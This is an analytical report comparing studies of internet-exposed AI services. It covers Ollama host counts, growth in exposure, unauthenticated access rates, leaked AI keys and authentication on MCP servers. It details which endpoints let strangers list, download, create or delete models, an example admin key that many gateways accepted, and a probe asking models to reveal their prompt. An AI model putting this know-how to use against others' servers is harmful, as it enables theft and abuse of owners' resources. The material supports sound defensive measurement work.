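Counts from a single day or a current index are mostly in the tens of thousands, while TrendAI's counts over several months are above 100,000. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and Censys, shows how both can be right. Over 293 days, apparently from March to December 2025, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different Ollama hosts. Each observation means that a scan found a particular host at a particular time.

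If the scans recorded each reachable host once a day, an average day would have had about 24,700 hosts (7.23 million records divided by 293 days). This is a rough estimate, because SentinelLABS does not state how often the scans ran, but it is close to the 21,100 hosts that Censys found on one September day before removing decoys. The cumulative count of 175,108 is about seven times the estimate.

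Most of the difference comes from hosts that appeared briefly. SentinelLABS found that 36% of the hosts appeared exactly once, while another 13% appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. These shares allow a rough estimate of what each group would contribute to a daily count, again assuming one observation per host per day.

| How often the scans found a host | Number of hosts | Share of observations | Hosts on an average day |
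|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 63,000 | Under 1% | 200 |
| 2 to 100 times | 89,000 | 23% | 5,700 |
| More than 100 times | 23,000 | 76% | 18,800 |
| All | 175,000 | 100% | 24,700 |

The 63,000 hosts that appeared once make up more than a third of the cumulative count but less than 1% of a daily count. The 23,000 persistent hosts make up about an eighth of the cumulative count and three quarters of the daily one.

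A cumulative count can rise even if the number of servers exposed at any one time stays the same. Suppose that 20,000 servers are always online and that 500 new ones appear each day for one day only. After 293 days, the cumulative count is 166,500, although a scan on any single day finds 20,500.

Some hosts may have appeared only briefly because people switch them on for occasional use. SentinelLABS found evidence that suggests this: servers on home and telecom networks tend to store more models than others but are less often running one. Other servers may have changed address, which would make them look like new hosts each time if the researchers identified hosts by address, as scanners usually do. SentinelLABS cannot tell these cases apart, so the 175,108 hosts may well be far fewer computers.

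Some of the 23,000 persistent hosts may be decoys rather than real services. Commercial decoys run all day on cloud machines, so they would mostly fall in this group. SentinelLABS describes no step for removing them. Midway through the same period, Censys classed about half of the Ollama hosts in its own snapshot as likely decoys.

Hou and colleagues' figure of 155,423 is much closer to the cumulative totals, although it appears to be a count for a single date. Their description gives an end date but no start date. A FOFA search returns a year of records unless the user changes the setting, so if the researchers kept the default, their total would include many servers that were no longer online. Decoys may also have raised the total. Amazon hosted 88,257 of the 320,102 services, and the researchers don't mention filtering out decoys.

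A snapshot that excludes decoys is the better measure of how many Ollama servers an attacker could reach today. The most careful one for 2025 is Censys' count of 10,600 reachable servers, only about 1,500 of which answered a test prompt. The 25,000 to 30,000 reported for May 2026 is best compared with the unfiltered 21,100, unless the researchers removed decoys. A cumulative count is more useful for estimating how many people have ever exposed a server, which matters because an attacker needs only a few minutes to copy a model or misuse a tool.

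Comparing the two kinds of count, or counts made by different methods, produces false growth. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) compares 25,000 servers with the 1,139 that Cisco's research group Talos had found seven months earlier, in September 2025, and calls it a 22-fold increase. Censys found 21,100 that same month, or 10,600 excluding likely decoys. Measured against Censys's counts, the increase is between 18% and 136%. Trend Micro's own figures aren't directly comparable either. Trend Micro (2025) reported in July 2025 that it had found more than 10,000 Ollama servers without authentication, while its figure of 230,000 for the following autumn covers four months and includes servers whether or not they required a credential.

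### Growth from October 2025 to July 2026

The best evidence on growth comes from Censys, which counted the internet addresses exposing 44 AI-related products. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that the count rose from 164,088 in October 2025 to 267,915 in July 2026, or 63% in nine months. Exposed industrial control systems rose by about 4% in two and a half years. Censys has published an academic account of how it maps the internet (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025, *Censys*), so outsiders can examine its general method much more closely than they can Wallarm's.

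The total depends heavily on which products count as AI. n8n has the most hosts, with 113,926, or 43% of the July total. Without it, the total would be about 154,000. n8n began as an ordinary automation program, and its developers now promote it for coordinating AI agents. A scan can't distinguish an n8n server that passes customers' questions to a model, which clearly belongs in the count, from one that only copies orders from a web shop into a spreadsheet, which doesn't.

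According to Hinton, two thirds of the exposed n8n servers had n8n's own port open to the internet, with no proxy in front. Scanners can find such servers easily, and the setup suggests that many owners installed n8n and left it as it was.

OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines, may account for half of the growth. Its first version with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026, so the October total includes no OpenClaw panels. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) states that the final report included more than 54,000 exposed OpenClaw panels, while the total rose by about 104,000 addresses. If few of the OpenClaw addresses also ran another AI product, exposure of everything else grew by about 30%.

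The number of exposed OpenClaw panels changed quickly. Censys found two on 11 January and, according to its *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026), more than 21,000 on 31 January. It counted 63,070 on 31 March and 85,478 a week later, but the figure in its final report is lower. A comparison between October and July therefore misses the peak in April. Another article on longform.social (2026) contrasts the March figure with the 135,000 that the security company SecurityScorecard reported in February, and describes both methods as sound. It adds that closing OpenClaw's usual port removed a machine from the headline count, although other services on that machine, such as remote desktop access, could stay exposed.

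In an earlier preview of the report, Censys (2026) counted about 183,000 addresses in October 2025 and over 294,000 in July 2026, across 43 tools. The final report covers one more product, yet its totals are about 10% lower for October and 9% lower for July. Adding a product cannot reduce a count of distinct addresses, so Censys must have removed hosts or tightened its fingerprints.

Censys most likely removed false AI hosts between the preview and the final report, but this is an inference from a correction to the preview's count of industrial control systems. On 27 August, Censys noted that it had inspected those systems again and excluded some that were probably not real. This reduced the count from about 138,000 to 134,000. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* still gives the original figure. The note does not mention AI hosts, and the preview still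 gives their old totals. Their growth rate barely changed, from about 61% in the preview to 63% in the final report.

The growth rate is more sensitive to improvements in the scanner. Censys began to collect data on MCP servers on 24 April 2026. Four days later it had found 12,520 services, and by 6 May it had found over 21,000. Most of this 68% increase in eight days was surely due to the scanner still finding servers that already existed. The preview lists MCP servers among the AI infrastructure that the annual report would cover. If Censys included them in the 44 products, the October total contains none because Censys was not yet looking for them.

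Figures for a single product aren't affected by changes to the product list. In the preview, the number of exposed copies of Langflow grew by 169% over the nine months, and the number for the LiteLLM gateway grew by 97%. Both programs existed before October 2025. Unless Censys also became much better at recognising them, these figures are stronger evidence of people exposing more AI software than the 63% figure is.

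## How many exposed AI services answer without any credential

A service allows unauthenticated access if it carries out a request sent without a credential. Published rates of unauthenticated access among exposed AI services range from under 1% to about 80%, partly because the products differ and partly because researchers tested them with different requests.

### What a probe can ask for

A researcher's most basic check is to request the banner, the text a program sends to anyone who connects. Scanners use the banner to identify the software, but it doesn't show that a stranger can use the model, because a proxy may serve the front page to everyone and still require a password for everything else.

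Requesting a list of models is a better test. On Ollama, the endpoint `/api/tags` returns the name and size of every installed model. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) describes servers with more than 30 models, and others with private fine-tuned models that had taken months of work to train. The request puts almost no load on the owner's server, though the model names alone can reveal what an organisation is working on.

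If the server generates a reply to a stranger's prompt, the stranger can use the owner's hardware. This test also fails more often, for reasons unrelated to credentials. The server may have no model installed or too little memory to load its model, or the reply may take longer than the researcher will wait.

The most serious requests change the models on a server. Ollama has endpoints for deleting models, downloading new ones and creating a model with new standing instructions. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* points out that an owner would not notice altered instructions without checking for them.

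Nobody can responsibly measure how often such changes succeed on strangers' machines, because a successful test of the delete endpoint destroys a model. Claims about deletion are therefore usually inferred. Ollama's local API doesn't check credentials on any endpoint, so a server that lets a stranger list its models will very probably let them delete those models too, unless a proxy blocks the request.

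Sending even one prompt to an exposed server raises ethical problems. Marr sent Ollama servers only the word "Hello", but some replies showed that a server handled health questions or had links to a company's cloud systems. Intruder found 518 models that were connections to well-known commercial models, which someone presumably pays for by the token.

### What the reply proves

A researcher who sends thousands of requests will normally sort the replies by status code, and each code is easy to over-read.

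A 200 status code means the server handled the request successfully, but the model may not have run. Many web applications return 200 with the same home page or login form for any address, and a decoy may return 200 for everything. Hou and colleagues tried 16 endpoints on Jan, the chat program, and recorded at least one success on each, including six for images and audio. Only five of the 380 Jan services they sampled answered at all, and a few websites that return 200 for any address would produce the same result.

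A 401 is good evidence that the endpoint requires a credential, but only that endpoint. vLLM's key option, for example, leaves some endpoints open.

A 403 response means the server refused the request, but it doesn't always give the reason. The caller may lack permission, or a firewall may have blocked the caller's country or detected a scanner. A study that treats every 403 as proof of a login requirement will overstate how many services have one.

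A 404 normally means nothing exists at that address. The server may be running different software or a different version than the researcher expected, or a proxy may be hiding the endpoint. But a server that requires no credential can also return a 404. Ollama does this when a prompt names a model that isn't installed.

Hou and colleagues also received many 400 errors, which indicate a malformed request, mainly from demos built with Gradio, a toolkit for putting a model behind a simple web page. Other services don't reply, possibly because they have gone offline since the search engine recorded them. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a service requires a login. Among real servers, the share that answers successfully is a minimum estimate of how many allow unauthenticated access, but decoys in the sample can make the estimate far too high.

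### Thirteen products, one experiment

Hou and colleagues made the widest comparison between products, probing 13 of the 15 frameworks they had searched for. They left out FastAPI and AnythingLLM, which lack standard endpoints. For each product, they sampled up to 384 services, enough to keep the margin of error within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and sent requests without credentials to the endpoints in the product's manual.

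The last column below multiplies each product's response rate by the number of services found.

| Product | Services found | Answered, of those sampled | Rate | Estimated number that would answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 309 of 384 | 80.47% | 125,070 |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 2 of 381 | 0.52% | 200 |
| Jan | 28,445 | 5 of 380 | 1.32% | 370 |
| NextChat | 25,883 | 1 of 379 | 0.26% | 70 |
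| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 53 of 379 | 13.98% | 3,430 |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 42 of 375 | 11.20% | 1,700 |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 60 of 370 | 16.22% | 1,580 |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 10 of 362 | 2.76% | 170 |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 36 of 353 | 10.20% | 430 |
| GPT4All | 2,572 | 13 of 335 | 3.88% | 100 |
| Text Generation Web UI | 2,051 | 2 of 324 | 0.62% | 10 |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 1 of 188 | 0.53% | 2 |
| Llamafile | 39 | 29 of 36 | 80.56% | 30 |
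| All 13 | 311,810 | | 43% | 133,200 |
| All except Ollama | 156,387 | | 5% | 8,100 |

The Ollama rate of 80.47%, from a sample of 384, has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points (1.96 × √(0.8047 × 0.1953 / 384)). If the sample was random, the true rate for the services in the index was probably between 76% and 84%.

The same experiment gives different overall rates depending on how the products are combined. Weighting each product by its number of services gives 43%, which mostly reflects how many Ollama servers the researchers found, since Ollama accounts for 94% of the services that would answer. Leaving out Ollama gives 5%. Simply adding up the samples gives 13% (563 of 4,246 services), because the samples give vLLM almost as much weight as Ollama, which had 25 times as many services.

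The count of 155,423 Ollama hosts is doubtful, as earlier comparisons with other scans showed. Replacing it with Censys's unfiltered count of 21,100, and changing nothing else, lowers the overall rate from 43% to 14%. The 43% rate also can't be applied to 2026, because the mix of products has changed since April 2025. The sample included neither n8n nor OpenClaw, which Hinton ranks first and second in Censys's July 2026 count.

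The 80% figure is also hard to reconcile with the total of 155,423 servers. Together they imply that about 125,000 Ollama services were answering requests from anyone at the same time, but five months later Censys found only about a sixth as many hosts, even counting decoys. The total probably included many old records, in which case a random sample should have contained far more dead addresses. Perhaps the researchers sampled from the most recent records, or perhaps the index was full of decoys, which stay online and answer reliably.

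### Are the other products really so well protected?

Some of the 5% outside Ollama is less serious than it looks. The 53 Jupyter Notebook services that answered did so only at the endpoint that reports the software's version. Its six file endpoints and 13 endpoints for managing sessions and running code never responded in the sample. Gradio services also answered only at a configuration endpoint. Without these two products, the rate outside Ollama is about 2.5%.

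Several of the low rates are suspicious, however. vLLM, llama.cpp and ComfyUI don't require a credential by default either, so one would expect their rates to be closer to Ollama's 80% than to Open WebUI's 0.52%. Their operators may be more careful, since vLLM in particular is a tool for professionals. But domains like nellasushi.es may also have distorted the rates. That domain accounted for 6,206 of the services Hou and colleagues found, more than all the vLLM services in the study, and all 6,206 were served from two addresses. Such domains mostly matched ComfyUI, Jan and vLLM.

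The researchers attribute these clusters to prebuilt software packages that someone deployed many times. It seems at least as likely that a few machines were sending pages that matched the fingerprints, by chance or on purpose. In that case, thousands of the services had no AI software behind them and couldn't have answered a probe, with or without a key, so the rates for the three products would be too low.

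Open WebUI's low rate is more convincing because a second study supports it. Marr found that 24 of more than 12,000 sites (0.2%) had no login, which is well within the margin of error of Hou and colleagues' 2 in 381. Open WebUI requires users to log in unless the operator turns the requirement off.

Intruder's results for tools that build AI applications fall in between. About 8% of Langflow servers (25 of just over 300) had no login, and 3.5% of Flowise servers (92 of more than 2,650) exposed their workflows to visitors. One of those Flowise servers listed the names of its stored credentials but not their values. Marr notes that hiding the values gives only partial protection, because an attacker could still run the tools that use the credentials.

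### Listing, prompting and deleting on Ollama

Hou and colleagues also published results for each Ollama endpoint, and these show how much the rate depends on the request.

| Request | Servers that responded, of 384 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| List the installed models | 289 | 75.26% |
| Download a model to the server | 256 | 66.67% |
| Generate text, or chat | 220 | 57.29% |
| Upload a model from the server | 208 | 54.17% |
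| Delete a model | 109 | 28.39% |
| Create a model | 33 | 8.59% |
| Report the software version | 9 | 2.34% |

If each of the 384 Ollama servers received all 12 kinds of unauthenticated request, about 32% of the requests succeeded. The researchers write that Ollama and Llamafile "respond to over 80% of unauthenticated API requests", which can't be right for Ollama because no kind of request succeeded on more than 75% of its servers. The 80% must be the share of servers that responded to at least one kind of request.

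The figures for deleting and creating models need even more care. Hou and colleagues state that they sent only read-only requests, so they can't have deleted models on 109 servers. "Responded" presumably means something weaker, such as a reply to an incomplete request, so the 28% doesn't measure how many servers would let a stranger delete a model. Among real servers that list their models, the true share is probably much higher.

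The researchers attribute the low rate for the version endpoint to operators locking it down, but a fault in the probing seems more likely. An ordinary Ollama server reports its version without a credential, and it would be odd for operators to restrict that while leaving downloads open to anyone. Nine servers also responded at `/api/running`, which isn't in Ollama's documentation (the list of loaded models is at `/api/ps`). These servers may have been decoys that accept any address.

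In their analysis of risks, Hou and colleagues give lower figures for the same product of 70.57% for listing models and about 45% for generating text. They probably counted only replies that contained something usable. The 45% figure is the better estimate of how many servers a stranger could use, though the sample may include many decoys.

### The same test, with results from 15% to 57%

Two other groups sent prompts to Ollama servers and got far fewer answers.

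| Source | Servers asked | Servers that answered a prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues, all responses | 384 | 220 | 57% |
| Hou and colleagues, risk analysis | 384 | About 175 | 45% |
| Marr | Over 5,200 | 1,652 | 31% |
| Censys | About 10,600 | 1,569 | 15% |

Censys asked every model listed on each server "What is your purpose?" and "Could you remind me what your prompt is?" It found that 1,122 servers answered both questions and 447 answered only one. Censys could not tell whether timeouts caused the missing answers.

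All of these tests asked for generated text, so most of the difference must come from the servers or from what counted as an answer. Decoys could explain much of the gap between Hou and colleagues and Censys. Censys removed hosts that looked like decoys before sending any prompts, but Hou and colleagues don't mention doing this. If half the servers in a sample were decoys, and every decoy but only 15% of real servers answered, the overall rate would be about 57%. Censys also excluded roughly half of Ollama hosts. The agreement may be a coincidence, and some decoys surely don't answer prompts, but the calculation shows that the two results could be consistent.

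Marr sent "Hello" only to servers that listed a model. Censys's 10,600 presumably included servers with no model, which could not have answered. If about half of the 10,600 had no model, Marr and Censys would have found the same rate among servers with one. The share without a model may be even larger. Of the 1,100 or so servers that Cisco's Talos group found in September 2025, about 80% had no model available, according to the website of Tailscale, which makes VPN software. Strangers could still tamper with those servers, for example by uploading their own model.

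Intruder chose the 5,200 servers for its test because they had already listed a model, apparently for a caller with no credential. By that standard, nearly all of them allowed unauthenticated access. The model also worked on 31% of them when Intruder tried it. Marr presents the test as a way to see whether the servers would ask for a login, but the other 69% did not necessarily require one.

Marr also compares the 31% with 18% in Cisco's study and concludes that the problem is "trending upwards". The comparison doesn't support this, because Cisco calculated the share of all the servers it found that had a model open to strangers, while Intruder excluded servers without a model. The rate could have stayed the same or fallen and still produced these two numbers.

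A typical exposed Ollama server is likely to list its models for a stranger, but much less likely to answer a prompt on a given day. Censys's 15% is the most useful estimate of how many will answer, because it excludes likely decoys and includes servers with no working model. It is a poor measure of how many owners had set up a login.

### Did only 2% of 36,769 endpoints have a login?

In September 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reported that researchers at Mysterium VPN had found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints. Only 2% of them, about 735, had an "HTTP authentication gate". The other 36,000 or so may have been open to anyone.

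With an HTTP authentication gate, the server itself normally rejects the request with a 401 status and a header specifying the type of credential required. A browser may then show a plain pop-up box for a username and password. Most modern applications instead send the page with a 200 status, show a login form and check the password inside the application.

Nearly all Open WebUI sites require a login, but a scanner that requested only the home page and looked for a 401 response would record almost all of them as requiring no credential. It would put them in the same group as an Ollama server that answers anyone.

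A server without a login page may still require a key. It may show its front page or documentation to everyone and require the key only at the endpoint that runs the model. To detect this requirement, a scanner has to know the product and send a request to the right endpoint.

If Mysterium did test such endpoints, its result would be much stronger evidence of open access, though 403 and 404 replies would still need sorting. Without details of its method, we can conclude only that at least 2% of the endpoints required a credential. That figure isn't evidence that 98% of exposed AI services are open, and it doesn't contradict the 43% reported by Hou and colleagues, which counts services that responded to a request.

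### Why the software ships without a login

Some AI programs have no login because their developers expect them to run on a trusted machine or network. Hou and colleagues say the root causes of the exposure are this assumption, a preference for easy setup, and manuals that barely mention security. Marr also found, when Intruder read the source code of several projects, that many required no login on a new installation and gave the first visitor an account that could manage the whole application.

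There is a reasonable case for this design. If a program accepts connections only from the same computer, strangers can't reach it, so a password adds little protection against them. It also does little against malicious software on that computer, which could probably read the password from a configuration file. Requiring a password means every other program that uses the model has to store it, and beginners have one more thing to get wrong. A company may also prefer to control access to all its internal services at one VPN or proxy instead of managing a separate login for each.

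Developers of protocols make similar choices. The specification for MCP recommends OAuth but leaves authentication optional, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

The argument's weakness is that the network often changes after the developer has made the decision. Containers are a common example. A container runs a program in an isolated environment with its own localhost, so a server inside one usually has to listen on all of the container's interfaces before the rest of the machine can use it. Docker, the most popular container software, then makes a published port available on every interface of the host computer unless the user specifies an address. An operator on a rented cloud machine can therefore put the model online by copying one ordinary command, without changing a setting called "host".

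Cloud companies may add to the problem. Censys notes that many of the hosting providers with the most exposed Ollama servers publish tutorials for installing language models, some specifically for Ollama. SentinelLABS contrasts self-hosted servers with commercial platforms, where the provider monitors use and controls access centrally. Someone who follows a tutorial to install a model may not realise that they are now responsible for both tasks.

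Other operators open the server themselves. ComfyUI's status page can reveal the command that started the program. In Hou and colleagues' sample, 17 servers exposed this page, and operators had explicitly set about 41% of them to listen on every network interface. That is too few servers to give a reliable rate, but it does show that a safe default address is not enough when people have a reason to change it.

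Some exposed AI services require a key but accept the example key from their documentation. Wiz, a cloud security company, tested 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways and found that 294, or 9.6%, accepted "sk-1234" as the administrator's key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026). A probe that sends no credential would record these gateways as protected. The Hacker News had earlier published Intruder's finding that several projects put fixed passwords in their setup examples instead of having the installer generate a different one for each user.

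Hou and colleagues recommend that programs listen only on localhost by default and that sensitive endpoints require authentication even during local testing. Ollama already listens only on localhost by default, but it still had one of the two highest response rates in their study. Requiring authentication would probably help more, with some inconvenience for people who use the program only on their own laptop.

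As a compromise, an AI server could require a key only when the operator binds it to an address that other machines can reach. The database program Redis introduced a similar rule in 2016, after years of similar exposure. It refuses requests from other computers unless the operator has set a password or explicitly chosen an address. An AI server could go further and refuse to start on 0.0.0.0 until it has a key. This would protect an operator who copies that address from a help page, but not one who leaves Ollama on localhost and puts an open proxy or tunnel in front of it, because every request would then appear to come from the same machine.

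## When authentication is present but weak

A service that requires a credential can still be easy to break into. Wallarm counts static keys as weak authentication. The argument for this is that static keys leak and keep working afterward, one key often gives access to a great deal, and the owner seldom notices a theft.

### AI keys leak

GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials, searches public code on GitHub for them. It reports that 1,275,105 AI-service credentials leaked in that code in 2025, up 81% from 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026).

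Public commits (saved code changes) also rose by 43% that year, so the 81% rise in leaked AI credentials was a rise of about 27% per commit (1.81 / 1.43). Leaked credentials of all kinds rose by only 34%, so they became slightly rarer per commit. The number of AI keys in use must have grown a lot too, so the 81% rise doesn't show that any given key had become more likely to leak.

A match in such a search isn't necessarily a working key. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a paper on how AI agents handle credentials, calls this kind of count "a vendor measurement, not a census". The total depends on which patterns the detector recognises and how it treats duplicates. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in MCP configuration files on GitHub and could confirm that 2,117 of them, or 8.8%, worked. Many owners had followed popular setup guides, which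 tell users to paste the key straight into the file.

Keys also leak through websites. In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched the landing pages of about 10 million sites, using a September 2025 archive that includes all the code a browser loads. They found 1,037 strings that looked like OpenAI keys and sent each one to an OpenAI endpoint that only reports whose key it is. OpenAI accepted 181 (17%), which appeared on 256 sites. According to the paper, most of the rest were real keys that had already been revoked or replaced.

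Many of the developers had stored the key in a server setting, as security guides advise, but the tool that packs a site's code for browsers copied the setting's value into the public file. A search of the original source code would miss these leaks because the key appears only in the finished site.

*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found 2,934 different credentials, including OpenAI keys, in the source code of 3,209 small AI applications published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. There were fewer credentials than applications partly because people reuse keys. One user had put the same OpenAI key in three applications.

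### Leaked keys keep working

In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked when it found them in 2022, and 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. For credentials found in 2025, GitGuardian reports 77%. It seems that owners who replace a leaked credential do so early, and that a credential that still works after a year will probably work for another.

These rates cover every type of credential GitGuardian can test, not only AI keys. The 64% doesn't conflict with the 8.8% for MCP files or the 17% for OpenAI keys on websites, because it is a share of credentials that had worked at first. The two lower figures are shares of samples that included strings that had already stopped working, or were never real credentials, when researchers found them.

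Demir and colleagues checked older copies of the same web pages and found that a working credential had been public for 12 months on average across the 14 services they studied. They traced only credentials that still worked in September 2025, which biases the average upward by leaving out keys that owners had revoked within days. The average is also biased downward, because credentials still on the page will end up being public for longer than the study measured. OpenAI keys had shorter histories than most, partly because few sites used OpenAI before late 2022.

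Whether a key expires depends on the provider, and policies are changing. In June 2026 Anthropic still told developers that "API keys have no expiry". By November customers could set an expiry date for new keys, but not for existing ones.

### Broad access, and thefts that look like normal use

A new key often has more permissions than its owner needs. OpenAI's *Assign API Key Permissions* lists three permission levels for a user's key, "All", "Restricted" and "Read Only", and the default is "All". A developer who needs a key only to generate text has to change that setting to limit it.

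Google's API keys are the clearest example of excessive access. For more than a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Maps were not secret and could go in a web page's code, because they only identified which project to bill. The same keys gave access to Gemini, Google's AI model, if anyone in the organisation switched on the Gemini API for that project. In February 2026, Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, had found 2,863 such keys on public websites. Anyone with one of these keys could run up charges for the owner and possibly read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini. Some of the keys belonged to Google, including one that had been on a product's website since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

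The owners of these keys had followed Google's instructions, but the keys later became dangerous and the owners received no warning. The fault was in how Google assigned permissions, because a static key that gave access only to Maps would have stayed harmless.

The evidence that owners fail to notice theft is more indirect. A thief sends the same key as the owner, so stolen use looks ordinary unless the amount or the sender's address is odd. Demir and colleagues warned organisations that their keys were exposed and asked whether they had known. Most never replied, but of the 53 that acknowledged the warning, 39 had not known. This doesn't show whether they would have noticed someone using the key, but an owner who doesn't know that a key is public has little reason to look for misuse.

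### The case for static keys

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all issue static keys as a normal way to access their models. Classifying static keys as weak authentication therefore doesn't separate careless organisations from careful ones, because it covers almost every customer of the largest providers. Static keys are also easy to use. A student can create one and send a first request within minutes, while most short-lived tokens require an identity system the student doesn't have.

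Static keys are common, but providers now discourage them for some uses. Anthropic recommends them for experiments, scripts and servers whose owner controls where the secret is stored. For production systems on a cloud platform, it recommends short-lived tokens, whose general availability it announced in June in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026). OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar system that lets an administrator restrict access to a program running from one branch of a code repository.

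The better argument for static keys is that an owner can limit the damage by rotating them, narrowing their scope and setting spending caps.

Rotation means replacing a key at intervals and revoking the old one. It does little against a thief who uses a key within minutes of the leak, but it would disable the many leaked keys that still work years later. If every key lasted 30 days, none of the credentials from 2022 would have worked in 2026. Rotation is difficult because a business may use the same key in dozens of programs, and any program it forgets to update will stop working.

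Within two weeks of Demir and colleagues' warnings, the number of credentials exposed on the websites had fallen by 50%, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. This suggests that many owners removed credentials without disabling them. Owners took down 71% of the OpenAI key exposures. Deleting a key from a page does not disable it, so anyone who saved a copy or finds one in a web archive can still use it. After almost six months, 660 of the credentials still worked.

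Narrow scope works better when it is the default. Anthropic's limits on workspaces and network addresses help only if the customer chooses them. But each of its newer keys belongs to a particular person or program, so a former employee's key stops working when the organisation removes that employee. Google went further and made narrow scope compulsory. Google (2026) announced that the Gemini API had refused unrestricted keys since 19 June, and set September as the date for moving all users to a new type of key that opens only Gemini by default. The new key is still static rather than short-lived, so Google addressed the problem by limiting what the key could open and blocking leaked keys faster.

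Spending limits reduce the financial loss. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) mentions a developer who reported $82,000 in charges within 48 hours of a theft. A firm $500 limit would have stopped the charges much sooner. But the limit has to stop requests. OpenAI warns that spending alerts alone do not, and recommends "hard enforcement". Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* suggests a careful limit on automatic top-ups for the same reason. A spending limit does not protect uploaded files, and it lets a thief take the owner's service offline by using up the budget.

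Whether a key is static is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A key that expires in three hours, opens one workspace and works from one office is safer than a signed token that lasts ten years, although Wallarm's categories seem to rank them the other way round. An unrestricted key that never expires can fairly be called weak. Surveys could separate weak keys from safer ones by recording each key's lifetime and permissions, but an outside scanner can't see either, and Wallarm did not report them.

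### Credentials on 7,973 MCP servers

The largest public measurement of credentials on AI services covers 7,973 remote MCP servers. Zhou and colleagues, a group led from Fudan University, published it in May 2026.

The researchers searched FOFA and Shodan for headers and phrases that MCP servers use, such as `mcp-session-id` and `tools/list`, and excluded ordinary web pages. Removing duplicate combinations of address and port left 28,715 candidates. A script then sent each one the message that opens an MCP conversation and kept the 28% whose reply had the right structure.

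Two researchers independently checked a random sample of 100 servers that passed and found one that did not offer MCP tools. With a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%, or some 430 servers. The check also doesn't measure how many real MCP servers the script rejected. A server with a login may refuse the opening message, and if the script dropped some of those servers, the reported share without a login would be too high.

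| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No credential | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The three groups are close in size, and the largest requires no authentication. The size of the third group is probably the least certain, because a 401 reply doesn't show whether a server expects a permanent key or a short-lived token from a company's own login system.

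Under Wallarm's definition, static keys are weak. If servers with no credential also count as weak, 5,545 of the 7,973 servers, or 69.55%, would be insecure. Wallarm never explained how it classified servers with no credential, so it may have put them in neither category. In that case, the share would be 2,312 of the 4,740 servers with some authentication, or 49%.

Both results are well below Wallarm's 89%, but they cover a different population, so they can neither confirm nor refute it. Wallarm used 2024 data from its customers' systems, including internal ones, and MCP only appeared that November. Zhou and colleagues measured servers on the public internet. About a third of these used OAuth, probably because MCP's rules specify it, whereas a shop's chatbot API has no such rules.

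### OAuth between programs that have never met

In ordinary OAuth, a developer registers a program with a service in advance. For example, a calendar company that wants to read users' Google contacts fills in a form at Google, receives an ID for its program, and lists the callback address where Google may send login results. Google can then refuse to send them anywhere else.

Manual registration doesn't work well for MCP, because any AI application should be able to connect to any MCP server. The developers of a new coding assistant can't fill in thousands of forms, and the operator of a small server can't review every assistant. Dynamic client registration lets the application register itself. It sends its name and callback address to a registration endpoint, and the server returns an ID within moments, usually without human review.

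When the AI application first contacts the server, it receives a 401 response and directions to the authorization server, which handles logins. The application registers there if necessary. The usual OAuth login follows, and the authorization server sends the one-time code to the callback address.

Many MCP servers need a second login. For example, a server that gives an assistant access to a user's Notion documents must handle the assistant's login and also get permission from Notion. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 servers they later tested worked this way. Such a server must track which user and which application each login belongs to.

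MCP's rules for all this changed three times in just over a year:

| Version of the specification | What it required or recommended |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for web connections, with PKCE; dynamic registration recommended |
| June 2025 | A standard way to find the authorization server, and a check that each token was issued for the server receiving it |
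| November 2025 | A published client document preferred; dynamic registration kept mainly for older software |

In the November 2025 version, a program's ID is normally a web address where its developer publishes the program's name and callback addresses. To impersonate the program, someone would need to control that address, whereas dynamic registration lets anyone claim any name.

Authentication in MCP is optional. The OAuth rules that Zhou and colleagues describe as mandatory from March 2025 apply only to servers that choose to have a login. A server that lets everyone in can still comply with the specification, so the 40.55% are not necessarily breaking any rule.

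### How 2,428 servers became 119

Zhou and colleagues next examined how well the OAuth servers carried out these steps. They wanted to complete a real login on each server, but registering by hand with each operator would have taken too long, so they kept only servers that offered dynamic registration. This requirement and other practical obstacles excluded 95% of the servers.

| Reason for removal | Removed | Remaining |
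|---|---|---|
| Servers with OAuth at the start | | 2,428 |
| Advertised no registration endpoint | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicated another server | 387 | 731 |
| Turned out to need no login | 32 | 699 |
| Advertised a registration endpoint that did not exist | 50 | 649 |
| Failed to connect or run | 207 | 442 |
| Blocked outsiders through company access controls | 316 | 126 |
| Finished the login without any action by the user | 7 | 119 |

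More than a third of the 1,118 servers were duplicates, such as several copies of one project at different addresses, so the 7,973 probably include many duplicates too. The 40.55% is therefore a share of addresses and ports rather than of separate projects. The 32 servers that needed no login show that the first classification made a few mistakes.

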